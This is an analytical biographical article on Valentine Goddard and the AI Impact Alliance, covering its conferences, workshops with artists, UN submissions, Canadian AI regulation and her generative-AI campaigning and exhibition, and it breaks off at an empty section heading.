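# Valentine Goddard and the AI Impact Alliance

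## The founding of the Alliance and its conference, AI on a Social Mission

The AI Impact Alliance is a Montreal non-profit that works to give people outside the technology industry a say in how artificial intelligence (AI) develops and how governments regulate it. Valentine Goddard, a lawyer, mediator and artist, founded it in 2017 and has directed it since. Its first public project was a conference, AI on a Social Mission, which began in Montreal in January 2018 and, by the Alliance's count, had five editions.

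Goddard came to AI from law and community work. According to her Thrival Festival biography, she belongs to the Quebec Bar, has practised refugee, labour, social and administrative law, lobbied for better access to justice and taught comparative law in Japan. She also started projects in cultural mediation, which uses the arts to engage people with a subject, in her case human rights. The Canadian magazine Policy Options, which published her article about the first conference in February 2018, credited her with more than 20 years in community development. The D-Word's *Valentine Goddard*, a profile on a site for documentary makers, adds new media art and an elected seat on the board of the Montreal Museum of Fine Arts. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so these are better evidence of how Goddard presents her career than of its details.

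The conference's design reflects Goddard's background. She wrote in 2018 that she wanted to combine AI with social work and to "reach citizens through the community organizations and non-profits representing them". These are civil society organisations, which are independent of government and business and include charities, community groups and advocacy bodies. A tenants' association, for example, already represents people who are unlikely to attend a meeting about algorithms.

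Two other ideas recur throughout the Alliance's work, the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) and responsible AI. The SDGs are 17 goals that UN member states adopted in 2015 for 2030, on matters such as poverty, health and gender equality. *Faire évoluer l'IA vers plus d'équité*, from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), states that digital technologies including AI could directly help with 70% of the goals, but also that Africa has only 2% of the world's data centres. Responsible AI means designing, using and regulating AI with regard for rights, fairness, safety and accountability. In Montreal, the phrase also referred to the Montréal Declaration, which a team at the Université de Montréal was then drafting through public meetings. The Declaration's aims are an ethical framework for AI, a digital transition that benefits everyone and an open forum for discussion.

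The Alliance's mission has shifted. AMLD's *Valentine Goddard*, a speaker's page from about 2019 for the Applied Machine Learning Days in Switzerland, gives its aims as equipping civil society organisations with machine learning and pushing policy towards ethical AI. The D-Word profile, which dates from around 2021 judging by the projects it lists, describes workshops and training that help organisations choose a data strategy and avoid the risks of AI tools. MUTEK Forum's *Valentine Goddard*, from 2023 or later, gives the mission as responsible AI directed towards the SDGs. Startupfest's *Valentine Goddard* describes an organisation that studies AI's social implications through art. In an account written around 2024, the AI Impact Alliance says it "co-designs responsible AI with artists and cultural workers" and exists to ensure that artists take part in discussions of AI governance. That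 mission statement does not mention community organisations, though civil society is still among the audiences for individual projects.

These three phases seem to overlap. Goddard opened her 2018 article with the SDGs, and the Alliance says its conference has included artists since the first edition. The claim about artists lacks outside support. *AI on a Social Mission*, the event listing from the Montreal data science institute IVADO, mentions AI and data specialists, social scientists, ethicists, jurists and funding experts, but not artists. However, it was an advance listing rather than a full programme, so the claim may well be right.

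The founding date of 2017 comes from the Alliance and from Goddard's biographies, while her earliest profiles describe her only as founder of the conference. By March 2019 an outside body, the Montreal research centre CIRANO, was naming the Alliance as the organiser. The project seems to have been publicly known through the conference before it was known as the Alliance.

The Alliance calls itself a founding member of OBVIA, a Quebec-based research network on the social effects of AI, and of the Consortium for Responsible AI, which it associates with McGill, the Université du Québec à Montréal, Waterloo, Toronto Metropolitan and Western universities. The Alliance's conference programme, *AIOASM 2021 Explore an Ocean of Possibilities* (2021), names Ebrahim Bagheri, of what is now Toronto Metropolitan, as the consortium's leader. The Alliance mentions no duties, fees or voting rights for either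 membership, so it is unclear what membership involves. Its event partnerships are easier to confirm. CIRANO's *AI on a Social Mission Conference* records one for 2019, and *Partenariat et participation du Laboratoire de cyberjustice* (Benyekhlef and Callipel, 2019) records one with the Cyberjustice Laboratory, a research group on technology and the courts.

### The first conference

IVADO listed the inaugural conference for a single day, 25 January 2018, from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., with tickets at $40 to $400. Goddard, writing a month later, described a two-day event. She is probably right, because the Montréal Declaration drafting team's diary, *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*, lists a presentation on 26 January 2018 at an event called "AI in social work". That name looks like a loose translation of the conference's French name, *IA en mission sociale*.

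The keynote speaker was Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who helped found deep learning, the method behind most current AI. He called AI "both a hope and a danger". Start-ups showed how they used AI to save lives, make mental health information easier to access and tailor education to each pupil. Panels covered open data, data management in non-profits, legal frameworks and human rights. Participants then split into small groups of people from different professions, imagined an ideal use of AI and worked backwards to the tools it would require.

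Goddard reported that the event sold out, with about 200 participants, "including 50 nonprofits". Because this figure mixes people with organisations, it can't be used to work out what share of participants came from the community sector. The conference aimed to attract non-profits, and 50 is a respectable number for an AI conference in early 2018, if her count is right.

### What the participants proposed

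Goddard's Policy Options article records the recommendations. She wrote of "a lot of support" for one and a "loud and resounding consensus" on another, but reported no votes or dissents. The recommendations below are therefore the organiser's summary of what the discussion groups wanted.

They first wanted an independent public body to oversee AI. Its experts would audit systems that might decide whether a citizen receives a public service. It would also hear complaints, look for recurring problems and recommend changes. Goddard suggested modelling it on an ombudsman, a watchdog, an auditing bureau or something like a financial markets authority. An ombudsman typically investigates and recommends, whereas a financial regulator can license and fine firms. She did not choose among these models, or say whether Ottawa or the provinces would create the body, who would pay for it, or whether it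 could compel a company to open its systems to inspection.

The groups also pushed for an "Ethical AI" certificate modeled on the system in which outside auditors certify companies against the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Any application, tool or platform using AI could apply. Assessment would have to be quick because the technology was moving quickly, and some categories could be fast-tracked on grounds of public good or safety. Fast-tracking for safety is puzzling, since assessors should take time over the tools on which safety depends. Goddard also did not specify who would write the criteria, whether certification would be compulsory, or what would happen to a certificate when the software changed.

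Canada later moved towards the first of these proposals. In June 2022 the federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27. Goddard (2023), in *The role of AI regulation and data governance*, explained to a UN forum that the act would require those who build and manage "high-impact" systems to reduce the risks of harm and bias. The bill provided for an AI and Data Commissioner, but as an official within the responsible ministry rather than the independent body that the conference had asked for. It died in January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session, and Canada entered 2026 without a general AI statute. Certification has made more progress. In December 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard against which auditors can certify organisations in Canada and elsewhere. The certificate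 covers an organisation's procedures for managing AI, not the ethics of a particular tool. Goddard did not attribute the bill to her conference, and the standard came from an international committee.

The participants wanted the public and researchers to be able to use data, and some suggested that a public body hold it in trust and look after its quality. They did not settle which data this would include or whose permission it would require. The same article also calls for citizens to control their own data, which makes the question of permission harder. Goddard asked whether a government could presume everyone's consent to data-sharing because it would benefit public health, but she did not answer the question.

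The proposal for data co-operatives, or "data co-ops", was the one aimed most directly at the community sector. Non-profits would receive funding for data analysis and form a co-op in each sector, owned by the communities it served. Twenty food banks, for example, might pool their records, find the neighbourhoods that none of them reaches, and share the cost of an analyst that none could afford alone. The members, rather than a software supplier, would decide who else could use the records. Goddard did not say whether the people described in the data, such as food bank clients, would be voting members, and she did not name a funder.

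The broadest proposal was legal reform. Legislators would protect privacy and citizens' control over their data, guard against psychological manipulation, and grant a right to an explanation and an appeal when an algorithm's prediction or recommendation put human rights at stake. The proposal included no draft provisions and did not divide the work between federal and provincial governments. The fiscal ideas were a little more concrete. Companies that collaborated across sectors would get a tax break like the one for research and development, and a tax on profitable uses of data would pay for public services and for AI research in the public interest. Goddard did not set a rate or define a profitable use, though most of the argument over such a tax would be about that definition.

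The final proposal was the Social Impact Index, which would rate companies' contributions to society for investors and public funders. It would draw on social return on investment (SROI), the estimated money value of a project's social benefits divided by its cost. In an invented example, a company spends $100,000 on a service that helps 100 people into work, and an assessor values each of those outcomes at $3,000. The benefits come to $300,000 and the ratio is 3 to 1. If a more cautious assessor estimates that half of the people would have found work anyway, the benefits fall to $150,000 and the ratio to 1.5 to 1, although the service, its cost and the 100 people are the same.

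If a government funded every company that scored above 2 to 1, this company would get the money under the first assessor but not under the second. Ranking the applicants would not solve the problem, because a rival at 2 to 1 would rank below this company under the first assessor and above it under the second. The ranking would hold if a single assessor marked down every applicant by the same proportion, so the index most needs one set of rules for valuing benefits and someone other than the applicant to apply them. Goddard described neither. Under the proposal, organisations would get help developing their own SROI figures, and governments could use algorithms to judge whether a company rated highly enough for public funding. An algorithm that decides who receives public money is a natural candidate for audit by the oversight body in the first recommendation, though the article does not make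 this connection.

Bengio's session at the 2020 conference returned to this weakness. According to AI on Social Mission's *AIOASM 2020 PROGRAM* (2020), he was to discuss corporations as "learning agents" that respond to incentives, whether the SDG indicators were a good starting point for measuring their conduct, and how to stop companies from overfitting the metrics. A machine-learning system overfits when it matches the quirks of its training data and then does badly on new data. Similarly, a company can raise its score without doing more good, for instance by counting people who would have found work without its help. The programme set aside an hour to discuss these questions and proposed no solution.

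### Later editions

The second edition took place in Montreal on 21 and 22 March 2019. CIRANO's chief executive, Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, was due to speak on the second day about public institutions and the impact of new technology. The Alliance later said that the Quebec Bar had recognised the event as ten hours of continuing education for lawyers. The event's overall theme and any resulting recommendations are undocumented.

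The third conference was planned for early 2020. By mid-March, as the pandemic closed public life, a February notice carried the heading *POSTPONED* (2020), and the conference was held online over two days that November. Its organisers first sought sponsors for a special edition on "Creative AI", but by November the announcement *AI on a Social Mission* (2020) described the focus as an inclusive economic recovery. The final programme covered both themes, with talks on automation and skills, the conditions of people who label data for AI systems, and whose voices ethics guidelines reflect, as well as many sessions on art and storytelling.

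The conference on 18 and 19 November 2021 focused on oceans and gender equality in the digital economy. Jessica Leblanc of TIESS, a Quebec organisation for the social economy, joined a panel on who owns shared data, a topic close to the data co-ops of 2018. Data scientists advised start-ups on whether AI could help them and whether they had the data for it. The Alliance announced more than $10,000 in prizes and services, some of it for AI art.

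The fifth edition, held online on 16 and 17 November 2022, covered AI regulation, gender and climate. AI Impact Alliance's *5th edition Program Overview* (2022) lists speakers including a federal official responsible for AI policy, experts from Kenya, Indonesia, Chile and Japan, and Bengio on the case for public investment in areas that private investors will not fund. Counting the postponed conference once, the five editions are those of 2018, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022.

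Sponsors helped pay for the events, on terms that fit poorly with their purpose. AI on a Social Mission's prospectus (2020) offered 10 minutes of speaking time for CA$2,000, rising to 25 minutes for CA$20,000, and the two most expensive packages gave sponsors priority in asking Bengio questions. In AI Impact Alliance's *Partners on Board* (2021), speaking slots started at CA$10,000. Goddard has argued that private companies find it much easier to shape AI policy than small civil society organisations do, and selling speaking time does nothing to narrow that gap. However, the Alliance said that sponsorship paid for free workshops for non-profits.

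The Alliance's figures for the conference's reach are hard to use. The 2020 announcement mentioned thousands of participants since the launch. In 2021 the Alliance claimed to have reached hundreds of thousands of people over four years, and in 2022 "over a hundred thousands viewers" over five. It did not explain how it counted them, and watching a clip on social media is not the same as taking part in a discussion group.

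There are few written results. Apart from the 2018 article, the clearest candidate is a policy brief, "Gender Equality and the Environment in Digital Economies", which Goddard cited at the UN in May 2023. The brief probably came from a working group with nearly the same name, which had set out to write guidelines for including gender in national and international AI policy. Goddard and Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University chaired the group's opening roundtable at the 2022 conference.

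## Workshops with artists and recommendations to the United Nations, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 the Alliance began to seek out artists, as it had non-profits the year before. Its programme Art Impact AI offered free day-long workshops on AI and planned to hold them in every Canadian province and territory. Goddard then took recommendations to the United Nations, first at an expert meeting in August 2020 and again in a statement in May 2023. The Alliance says the workshops led to UN policies on art. This is probably the largest claim it makes for any of its work, but there is little evidence for it.

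### Art Impact AI

The Alliance ran the workshops with UKAI Projects, an organisation that supports people working outside established arts institutions, and with support from the Canada Council for the Arts, the federal arts funder. *Artificial Intelligence and the Arts*, a notice by Cooper from New Brunswick's arts board, announced a day-long bilingual session in Fredericton on 16 September 2019. It had 20 places and required no technical knowledge, and the organisers hoped for a mix of cultures and artistic disciplines. Goddard was to lead in French, and Jerrold McGrath, who had run leadership workshops at the Banff Centre, was to lead in English.

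The workshops covered what AI could do in art and other sectors and its social, economic, political and ethical implications, according to Global News, which reported on the Saskatoon session. The organisers also asked the artists for recommendations on problems such as surveillance and privacy. The Alliance's description of the programme doesn't include the method for turning a day's conversation into recommendations. An idea that only one person supported would probably be kept if a facilitator recorded every suggestion, but might be lost in a vote or a summary written afterwards.

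Teaching people before asking for their views also affects their answers. Participants who have just learned about facial recognition, for example, will probably recommend something about it, so the recommendations partly reflect the organisers' choice of topics. This isn't necessarily a fault, since informed opinions are more useful to legislators than uninformed ones.

Goddard told Global News that art could shape AI policy "by informing the dialogue and understanding of the different implications". McGrath worried that if artists stayed out of the subject, many voices that might make the technology more ethical and humane would go unheard. Goddard's argument is more about what art does for people other than the artists. For example, a play about a family that loses its benefits because of a software error may reach people who would never read a consultation paper. *Report reveals creative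 engagement with AI*, from Goldsmiths, University of London, offers some independent support for her view. It describes a report in which creative practitioners help to define the questions that people should ask about AI. However, making policy also requires someone to draft rules, and a one-day workshop for beginners leaves little time for that.

The Alliance says that the programme engaged over 250 artists. Canada has ten provinces and three territories, so one session of 20 places in each would hold 260 people. For that figure to be right, nearly every seat must have been taken, or some provinces or territories must have had larger or additional sessions. The last workshop was planned for Montreal in April 2020, early in the pandemic, and is unlikely to have gone ahead in person.

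The workshops involved 250 artists, about one for every 2,800 people employed in Canada's creative sector. *The Art in Artificial Intelligence* (Vu and Laghaei, 2026) puts that employment at roughly 690,000, a total that includes media, design, marketing and heritage as well as the arts. The small number of participants isn't the main difficulty in treating their views as representative, because a random sample of 250 people would usually estimate the share holding an opinion to within about six percentage points.

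The artists volunteered for the workshops, so they may not represent the profession. Suppose that one artist in five is very worried about AI, and that worried artists are three times as likely as others to sign up. They would then fill 43% of the seats, and doubling the number of workshops would not change that share. The Fredericton session also took up a whole Monday, which must have ruled out many artists with day jobs. Larger exercises have the same limitation. PRA Inc.'s *National Arts and Culture Impact Survey* (2021) drew 1,273 individual responses, five times the Alliance's number, but the firm did not adjust the results to match the wider arts workforce.

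A self-selected group is much better at finding problems than at measuring how common they are. If artists in Fredericton and Saskatoon separately raised the same concern, a government would have good reason to investigate it, whatever share of the profession agreed. The workshops could therefore have supported claims about what artists in several provinces wanted, but not about what Canadian artists as a whole wanted.

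The Alliance planned to publish the findings and present them at its annual conference. The D-Word profile refers to an "Art Impact AI Report and Recommendations" that Goddard wrote, and the Alliance lists an "Art, AI and Society Composite" from 2019 among its achievements. Neither account gives any of the recommendations, and without them nobody can trace the artists' ideas into UN policy.

The programme led to residencies and the Art and AI Fellowships, for which the Alliance says it awarded four prizes in 2021. The D-Word profile describes the residencies as a space for research and dialogue on AI ethics through art. The Alliance's summary does not include the winners' names or the prize amounts, and the four prizes may be the same as the AI art prizes the Alliance announced for its November 2021 conference.

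### The 2020 expert meeting

Goddard reached the UN through its Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA). From 4 to 7 August 2020, the department held an online expert meeting on digital technologies and a "socially just transition", a move to sustainable development that shares the burdens and benefits fairly. Over 80 experts took part, according to UN DESA's *Socially just transition towards sustainable development*. The results were to be used in a report by the Secretary-General, which would inform the Commission for Social Development, a UN body of member states, in February 2021.

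Goddard's later biographies call her "a United Nations expert on AI policy and governance". The D-Word profile lists her as a member of two UN expert groups, one of them on the socially just transition. That group was a four-day meeting, so taking part did not mean holding a standing UN post. It was still a real opportunity, because the organisers had promised to pass the meeting's conclusions to higher levels.

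The title of her paper mentions recommendations on "how to ensure AI is a tool for social development" but does not mention art. UN DESA lists the paper without a summary, among about two dozen papers and presentations. The paper may well have discussed art, since Goddard had just spent months running workshops with artists, but the title is not evidence that it did.

The United Nations Secretary-General's report, *Socially just transition towards sustainable development* (2020), followed on 23 November. It mentions AI in two of its 65 paragraphs, once as an aid to medical diagnosis and once as a way to improve public services. Most of the report concerns inequality, social protection and people who still lack internet access, so it is an unlikely source for a policy on art and the governance of AI.

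The arts come up once, in paragraph 60, where the Secretary-General suggests policy fellowships that would let "researchers and practitioners in science, technology, engineering, arts and mathematics" contribute to policymaking. In the next sentence, he recommends the fellowships as a way to recruit people from groups underrepresented in "science, technology, engineering and mathematics", leaving out the arts. The word "arts" may have come from the common acronym STEAM, which matches the first list, or Goddard could have asked for it.

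A more obvious source for the fellowship idea is Deborah Stine's presentation at the same meeting, "A Proposal for an International SDG Science, Technology, and Innovation (STI) Policy Fellowship Program". Paragraph 60 of the report recommends "science, technology and innovation policy fellowship programmes". Other experts' contributions are also recognisable in the report. Richard Wilkinson spoke on how greater equality helps the transition to sustainability, and the report cites a book he co-wrote on inequality. Tommaso Ciarli's title referred to "Direction, Forecasting and Inclusion" in research, and the report calls for "directionality" in innovation and for technological foresight. Sheridan (2020) confirms in *SPRU experts give recommendations to UN DESA on role of digital technologies* that Ciarli and a colleague from the University of Sussex took part in the meeting's European session.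 The report's 78 footnotes cite nothing by Goddard or the Alliance, but they don't cite Stine either, so a missing citation can't prove that an expert had no influence.

The conclusions, from paragraph 62 onwards, do not mention the arts. Their eight recommendations cover subjects such as social protection, universal internet access and the barriers that marginalised groups face. One is that governments should work with civil society organisations on those barriers, and another is that digital rules should be made "in an inclusive and participatory manner". Goddard had argued for both since 2018, but so had many other people, and UN reports routinely call for participation.

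Claims about the workshops' influence have grown over the years. According to the D-Word profile, from around 2021, Goddard's report "resulted in her work with UNDESA" and in policy recommendations stressing the role of the arts. This is believable, especially if the recommendations were her own. According to the later Startupfest biography, the workshops' recommendations "have led to the adoption of international policies" on the arts and civil society, and the MUTEK Forum biography makes nearly the same claim. The Alliance writes of "UN policies highlighting the role of art in digital governance", but none of these sources names a policy.

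A recommendation becomes policy only when someone with authority adopts it, and the Secretary-General offered his as points that the Commission "may wish to consider". The UN Commission for Social Development's *Chair's Summary* (2021) records that the Commission opened its discussion with a panel on 8 February 2021. A passage on art in the resolution that followed would be much better evidence than paragraph 60, because member states negotiate and adopt resolutions. Goddard's biographies don't cite such a passage.

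Suppose artists in Fredericton had asked for seats on the bodies that advise governments about AI. To prove that their request influenced the UN, the Alliance would need to show it in a dated workshop report and again in Goddard's paper. It would then need a UN text that included the idea, ideally with an earlier draft that lacked it or a UN official who remembered where it came from. It would also have to rule out the other experts as the source, since any of them might have asked for the same thing. The meeting's own report would help link Goddard's paper to the UN text by showing whether the experts as a group had taken up her point.

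*When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) examined discussion of AI art from 2013 to 2025 and found a gap between what artists say and what is prominent in public discourse, which it calls "a governance failure with material consequences". If artists' concerns often get lost before they reach public debate, holding a workshop isn't enough to show influence. The available evidence shows that Goddard took part in a process that informed a UN report, and that the report mentions the arts once, in a proposal closely resembling another expert's. This evidence falls well short of supporting the claim that the workshops led to the adoption of UN policies.

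### Gender and the environment

Goddard's next UN project dealt with women and natural resources. According to the Alliance, she founded an international group of experts on gender equality and the environment in digital economies, and chaired it in 2021 and 2022. The MUTEK Forum biography describes her as a co-chair, which fits better with the roundtable she led with Eleonore Fournier-Tombs in 2022. The Alliance says the group's recommendations were presented to "UN stakeholders" and connects them to the Women, Peace and Security agenda, the UN's effort since 2000 to involve women in preventing and resolving conflict.

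The clearest sign of what the policy brief proposed is Goddard's May 2023 statement, which cites it in support of the "co-governance of natural resource data" with attention to gender. Such data might describe fish stocks, groundwater or mineral deposits. Under co-governance, the people who depend on a resource would share decisions about what to record and who may use the records. One way to share those decisions would be through marine data trusts, in which trustees manage data about the sea on behalf of others. The D-Word profile mentions Goddard's interest in these trusts.

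In a hypothetical fishing village, men own the boats and women gather shellfish along the shore. A monitoring project puts trackers on the boats, and a model uses the results to divide up fishing rights. The women's catch never enters the data, so the model treats the shore as unused and the government leases it to a fish farm. Women with a say in the project's design could have insisted that it count the shellfish, whereas more accurate software would not have helped. Goddard links resource data to human security, and a lease like this might start a conflict.

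### The 2023 statement and Canada's AI bill

Goddard prepared the statement for a UN forum on science, technology and the SDGs on 4 May 2023. She focused on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, then before Parliament, and presented the bill's aims without criticism. These aims included protecting privacy and Indigenous rights, setting common requirements for trade in AI systems, and avoiding overlap with existing law.

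She expected consultation to settle the meaning of "harm" and "high impact". The bill left the criteria for high-impact systems to later regulations, so anyone who helped draft those would have helped decide which systems the law covered. But it already defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. The village in the example above could have lost its shore without this counting in law as harm to the community or the sea. She didn't mention this large omission, although she had just led a group on the environment.

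Goddard pointed out that small civil society organisations would have been at a disadvantage in drafting those regulations. A company with a legal department can answer a consultation in a few weeks, while a women's shelter with four employees has to take one of them away from the shelter's work. She added that women make up a high proportion of the civil society sector, so shutting it out also shuts out women. Her point about small organisations is stronger than her point about women, because employing many women doesn't by itself qualify an organisation to speak for women, and she gave no figures. She didn't propose a remedy here, though paying small organisations for their time would be an obvious one.

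She also demanded that AI laws incorporate the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and therefore respect data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to control data about their communities and lands. A 2021 statute had already committed Canada's federal government to making its laws consistent with the Declaration, so she was partly asking it to keep that commitment. This demand is in tension with her proposal for co-governance. Data sovereignty would let a First Nation refuse to share data about its river, but if it held one seat on a board of five, the other members could outvote it. The demand and the proposal are compatible only if the First Nation can veto uses of its own data, and Goddard did not say whether it could.

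Her last and most ambitious proposal was that the people or institutions that enforce AI laws should also have to ensure that AI and data serve the SDGs, through funding, investment and incentives. There is a good case for this. A regulator whose only task is to prevent harm has little reason to care whether anyone builds a useful but unprofitable tool, such as a crop-disease detector for farmers who can't pay for it. Regulators also see many systems up close, so they should know which ones work. The Secretary-General had made a related argument in his 2020 report, where he criticised the poor alignment between innovation policy and the SDGs and called on governments to steer new technology towards sustainable development. Any influence on this point may therefore have run from the UN to Goddard.

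The objection is that an agency which promotes a technology becomes reluctant to police it. If the regulator pays for the crop-disease detector and farmers later complain that it ruined their harvest, a finding against the developer would also call the regulator's judgement into question. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency in 1974, largely because of this conflict. In 1996, after a fatal airline crash, Congress also removed the promotion of civil aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's mandate.

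Goddard's goal differs from promoting an industry, since a regulator could serve the SDGs by rejecting a harmful project as well as by funding a good one. But a regulator that funds projects would have a conflict of interest when investigating their results. A separate agency could make the grants instead. Canada's bill already had a similar conflict, because its AI and Data Commissioner would have worked inside the ministry responsible for developing Canadian industry.

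Goddard may have had a more direct way to raise such points in Canada. The Alliance and her biographies for Startupfest and MUTEK Forum describe her as a member of Canada's AI Advisory Council, which the federal government set up in 2019. These descriptions probably all come from Goddard or her organisation, and they don't include the dates of her term or any advice she gave. A seat would have let her make her case to officials but not vote on legislation.

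In November 2023 the minister responsible for the bill proposed amendments listing seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring and health care. Parliament had not passed the amendments when the bill lapsed in January 2025, so the regulations that Goddard wanted women's and Indigenous organisations to help write were never made.

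## Grants, art and campaigning on generative AI, 2023 to 2026

By the time Goddard wrote her UN statement in May 2023, image and text generators had given artists a more personal stake in AI policy than they had at the 2019 workshops, where they discussed surveillance and privacy much as any citizen might. Developers train these systems on large collections of existing works, so a company can use an illustrator's portfolio to build a product that competes with the illustrator for commissions.

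Much of the cultural sector shares the complaints about consent and income. The Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions (CDEC, 2025) argues that developers use protected works and performances without permission or payment, then sell output that leaves many creators unable to live from their art. Goddard also objects to bias. On the website of her exhibition *Algorithmic Frontiers*, she describes giving generators her drawing of a young girl and getting back versions that took off the girl's trousers or gave her breasts. In another case, she spent a couple of hours giving an older woman darker skin, wrinkles and silver hair, and the software removed them in seconds. Such bias makes the consent problem worse because, she argues, people whom a generator misrepresents must upload more of their own work to correct it.

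Goddard also worries about dependence on a few large companies. She used Runway's video generator, whose user agreement lets artists keep ownership of what they upload but allows the company to use it to improve its product and make money. She also says that Google DeepMind approached her about an art project that would give 5% of the budget to the artist and the rest to AI research and "disguised lobbying". By her account, the only one available, she refused and started campaigning for limits on how technology companies use artists.

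### The petition

Goddard's petition, "Join the Art Impact AI Coalition & Support Artists Voices on the Future of AI", was on Change.org by June 2023. In *Vagues de soutien*, Goddard (2023) expected it to reach 1,400 signatures on 17 June, with about 300 of them added after an illustrators' association and a regional cultural council told their members about it. That autumn, AI Impact Alliance's *Generative AI in Arts* put the total at "almost 2000". Mozilla Foundation (2024) reported more than 2,000 in March 2024, and the Change.org page *Creative Economy* gives a final count of 2,075. The Alliance's current figure of "nearly 2,000" therefore seems to be out of date.

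Goddard lists eight guidelines, under which co-creating responsible AI with artists means supporting:

1. art that acknowledges the politics of AI and contributes to its governance;
2. scenarios that give people a sense of agency and avoid dystopia, fear or panic;
3. interactive and immersive work that helps people learn together;
4. projects that treat inclusion as part of good design, with juries considering who leads and who benefits;
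5. public art in all sorts of neighbourhoods, and less of it in institutions;
6. projects that recognise several sources of knowledge and give credit;
7. authentic art with concrete objectives, such as reconciliation with Indigenous peoples, human rights or the SDGs;
8. policies that respect artists' intellectual property and moral rights, as well as cultural intellectual property.

Moral rights include an artist's rights to be credited and to object to harmful distortions of a work. The eighth guideline is the only one that deals directly with the law, and none of the eight mentions payment for training data. The other seven mostly concern which art projects deserve support, so an arts council could adopt them immediately, but they contain little that could be made into law.

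In her exhibition notes, Goddard asks more specifically for affordable ways for artists to defend their rights, a mechanism for sharing profits, and a ban on companies using public money to influence AI policy. She also asked ministers for a cross-departmental team to monitor how generative AI affects women and marginalised groups, which a government could set up without waiting for legislation. The ban would be harder to write because a company with a public research grant may also employ the people who best understand a technical rule, and Goddard does not say when their advice would become undue influence.

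### The claim about consultations

According to AI Impact Alliance's *What we do*, the petition "has resulted in a significant number of large-scale consultations" on generative AI, but the page doesn't name them. The obvious candidate is the federal consultation on copyright and generative AI, which opened in October 2023, at least four months after the petition went online.

Goddard also had a plausible way to reach the officials responsible. She reported in June that Canada's AI Advisory Council, which she belonged to, had agreed to put the petition on the agenda for its next meeting. The council advises the minister of innovation, whose department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), ran the consultation. Council minutes showing that members asked for a consultation would considerably strengthen her case.

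However, the government had already consulted on copyright and AI in 2021, two years before the petition. Cultural Policy Hub's *Innovation, Science, and Economic Development Consultation on Artificial Intelligence & Intellectual Property* (2023), a guide from OCAD University in Toronto, notes that the 2023 consultation paper summarised the earlier responses. The government said it was returning to the subject because of the rapid rise of AI. It asked about the use of protected works in training, the ownership of AI-generated works, and liability when such works infringe copyright. The guide lists bias, Indigenous sovereignty and human rights among the topics the government left out, and these are closer to the petition's guidelines than most of the topics it included.

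Larger groups were also lobbying. The coalition known in English as CDCE told a parliamentary committee that it represented over 350,000 creators and nearly 3,000 cultural enterprises (CDCE, 2024). The petition may have added to the pressure, but the government had enough reason to consult without it. Goddard seems not to have claimed at the time that the petition prompted the consultation. In *Generative AI in Arts*, Goddard (2023) urged signers to respond before the deadline, which was then 4 December and later became 15 January 2024.

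There is better evidence that she helped artists take part. She joined the Cultural Policy Hub as an affiliate, contributed to the discussions behind its guide and sent the guide to the petition's signers. Culture Days' *Artists and AI, an open conversation* (2023) records that she also spoke on a public panel on 13 October 2023.

The petition closed on 25 April 2024 with a declaration of "Victory", which Change.org leaves to the person who started the petition. Updates posted the same day announced the Art, AI, Law and Society Resource Cluster, a new Alliance programme with Canada Council support. This programme is easier to connect to the campaign than any federal consultation is.

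### Algorithmic Frontiers

The exhibition began with a picture of a pear, which an early image generator produced in 2019 when Goddard gave it the words "women", "beauty" and "imperfect". In February 2020, women from over 40 countries contributed nearly 3,000 words in response to three similar prompts, "Woman", "Beauty" and "Imperfection". Goddard later put the words on an interactive map. For "Imperfect", the words included "ache", "war", "bruise" and "stain".

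Mozilla Foundation (2023) chose the project, then called Pear AI, as one of 11 winners of its Creative Media Awards, each worth between US$15,000 and US$30,000. The exhibition opened online on 8 March 2024, International Women's Day, with 12 works. Goddard usually started from her own watercolours, films or drawings, used a commercial generator to make variations, and painted over a still image from the result. In her notes, she also discusses a policy question for each work.

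Mozilla describes the women's words as the "training dataset" for the art, which is misleading. A few thousand words could not teach a system to make pictures, and in her notes Goddard credits commercial products such as DALL-E and Runway. She used the words as inspiration, and sometimes as text within the images. For "Peace & Doves" she partly trained a Runway model on her own art, but this customised an existing system. The women's contributions therefore gave the exhibition its themes but did not remove the biases that had produced the pear.

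Goddard would register copyright in "Whale's Breath", which grew out of film and painting she made more than ten years earlier, but wouldn't dare register some of the others. She decides roughly by how much of the result she controlled. The federal government was considering a similar question. Its options included limiting copyright to human-made works and crediting whoever arranged for the work's creation. Under the second option, Goddard could probably claim all 12.

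Visitors could respond on Pol.is, a platform where people post comments and vote on those of others. The opening comments appeared as anonymous, but Goddard disclosed on the site that she had written them. Organisers normally supply opening comments on Pol.is so that the first visitors have something to vote on, but doing so gives the organiser a good deal of influence over the subjects people discuss.

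The exhibition also included a chatbot, Explor'art, built with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a typical RAG system, software cuts a set of documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning. It converts the visitor's question the same way and finds the closest passages, often by comparing the angles between vectors. For example, if the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), a passage with the vector (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity score of 0.96 and ranks above one with the vector (0, 1), which scores 0.6. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more. The system then sends the question and the best passages to a language model, which writes the answer.

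Goddard supplied the policy documents and artworks. Mozilla says the chatbot was trained on these instead of a massive dataset from the web, but retrieval does not normally train the language model. Whichever model Goddard used had almost certainly learned to write from an enormous amount of other people's text. Her documents could improve its answers on subjects they covered, and they made it easier to trace an answer to a source, but they could not change what the model had already learned. For example, if asked to invent a story about a famous painter, it might still make the painter a man, even after retrieving a report on sexism in museums.

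Consent has the same limit. If an artist asks the operator to delete her essay from the collection, the chatbot can stop retrieving it that day. But this doesn't help a novelist whose books the developer used without permission to train the underlying model. If the operator rents that model, the developer may earn a fee each time a visitor asks about artists' rights. A model trained only on licensed and public-domain works would address the consent problem much better, though it could still have biases.

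The Alliance also lists documentaries among its work on AI and society. They include *Ma Mer*, an interactive documentary that Goddard co-directed, and *Indigenous Algorithms*, which it describes as "under consultation".

### Art-Laws and creativism

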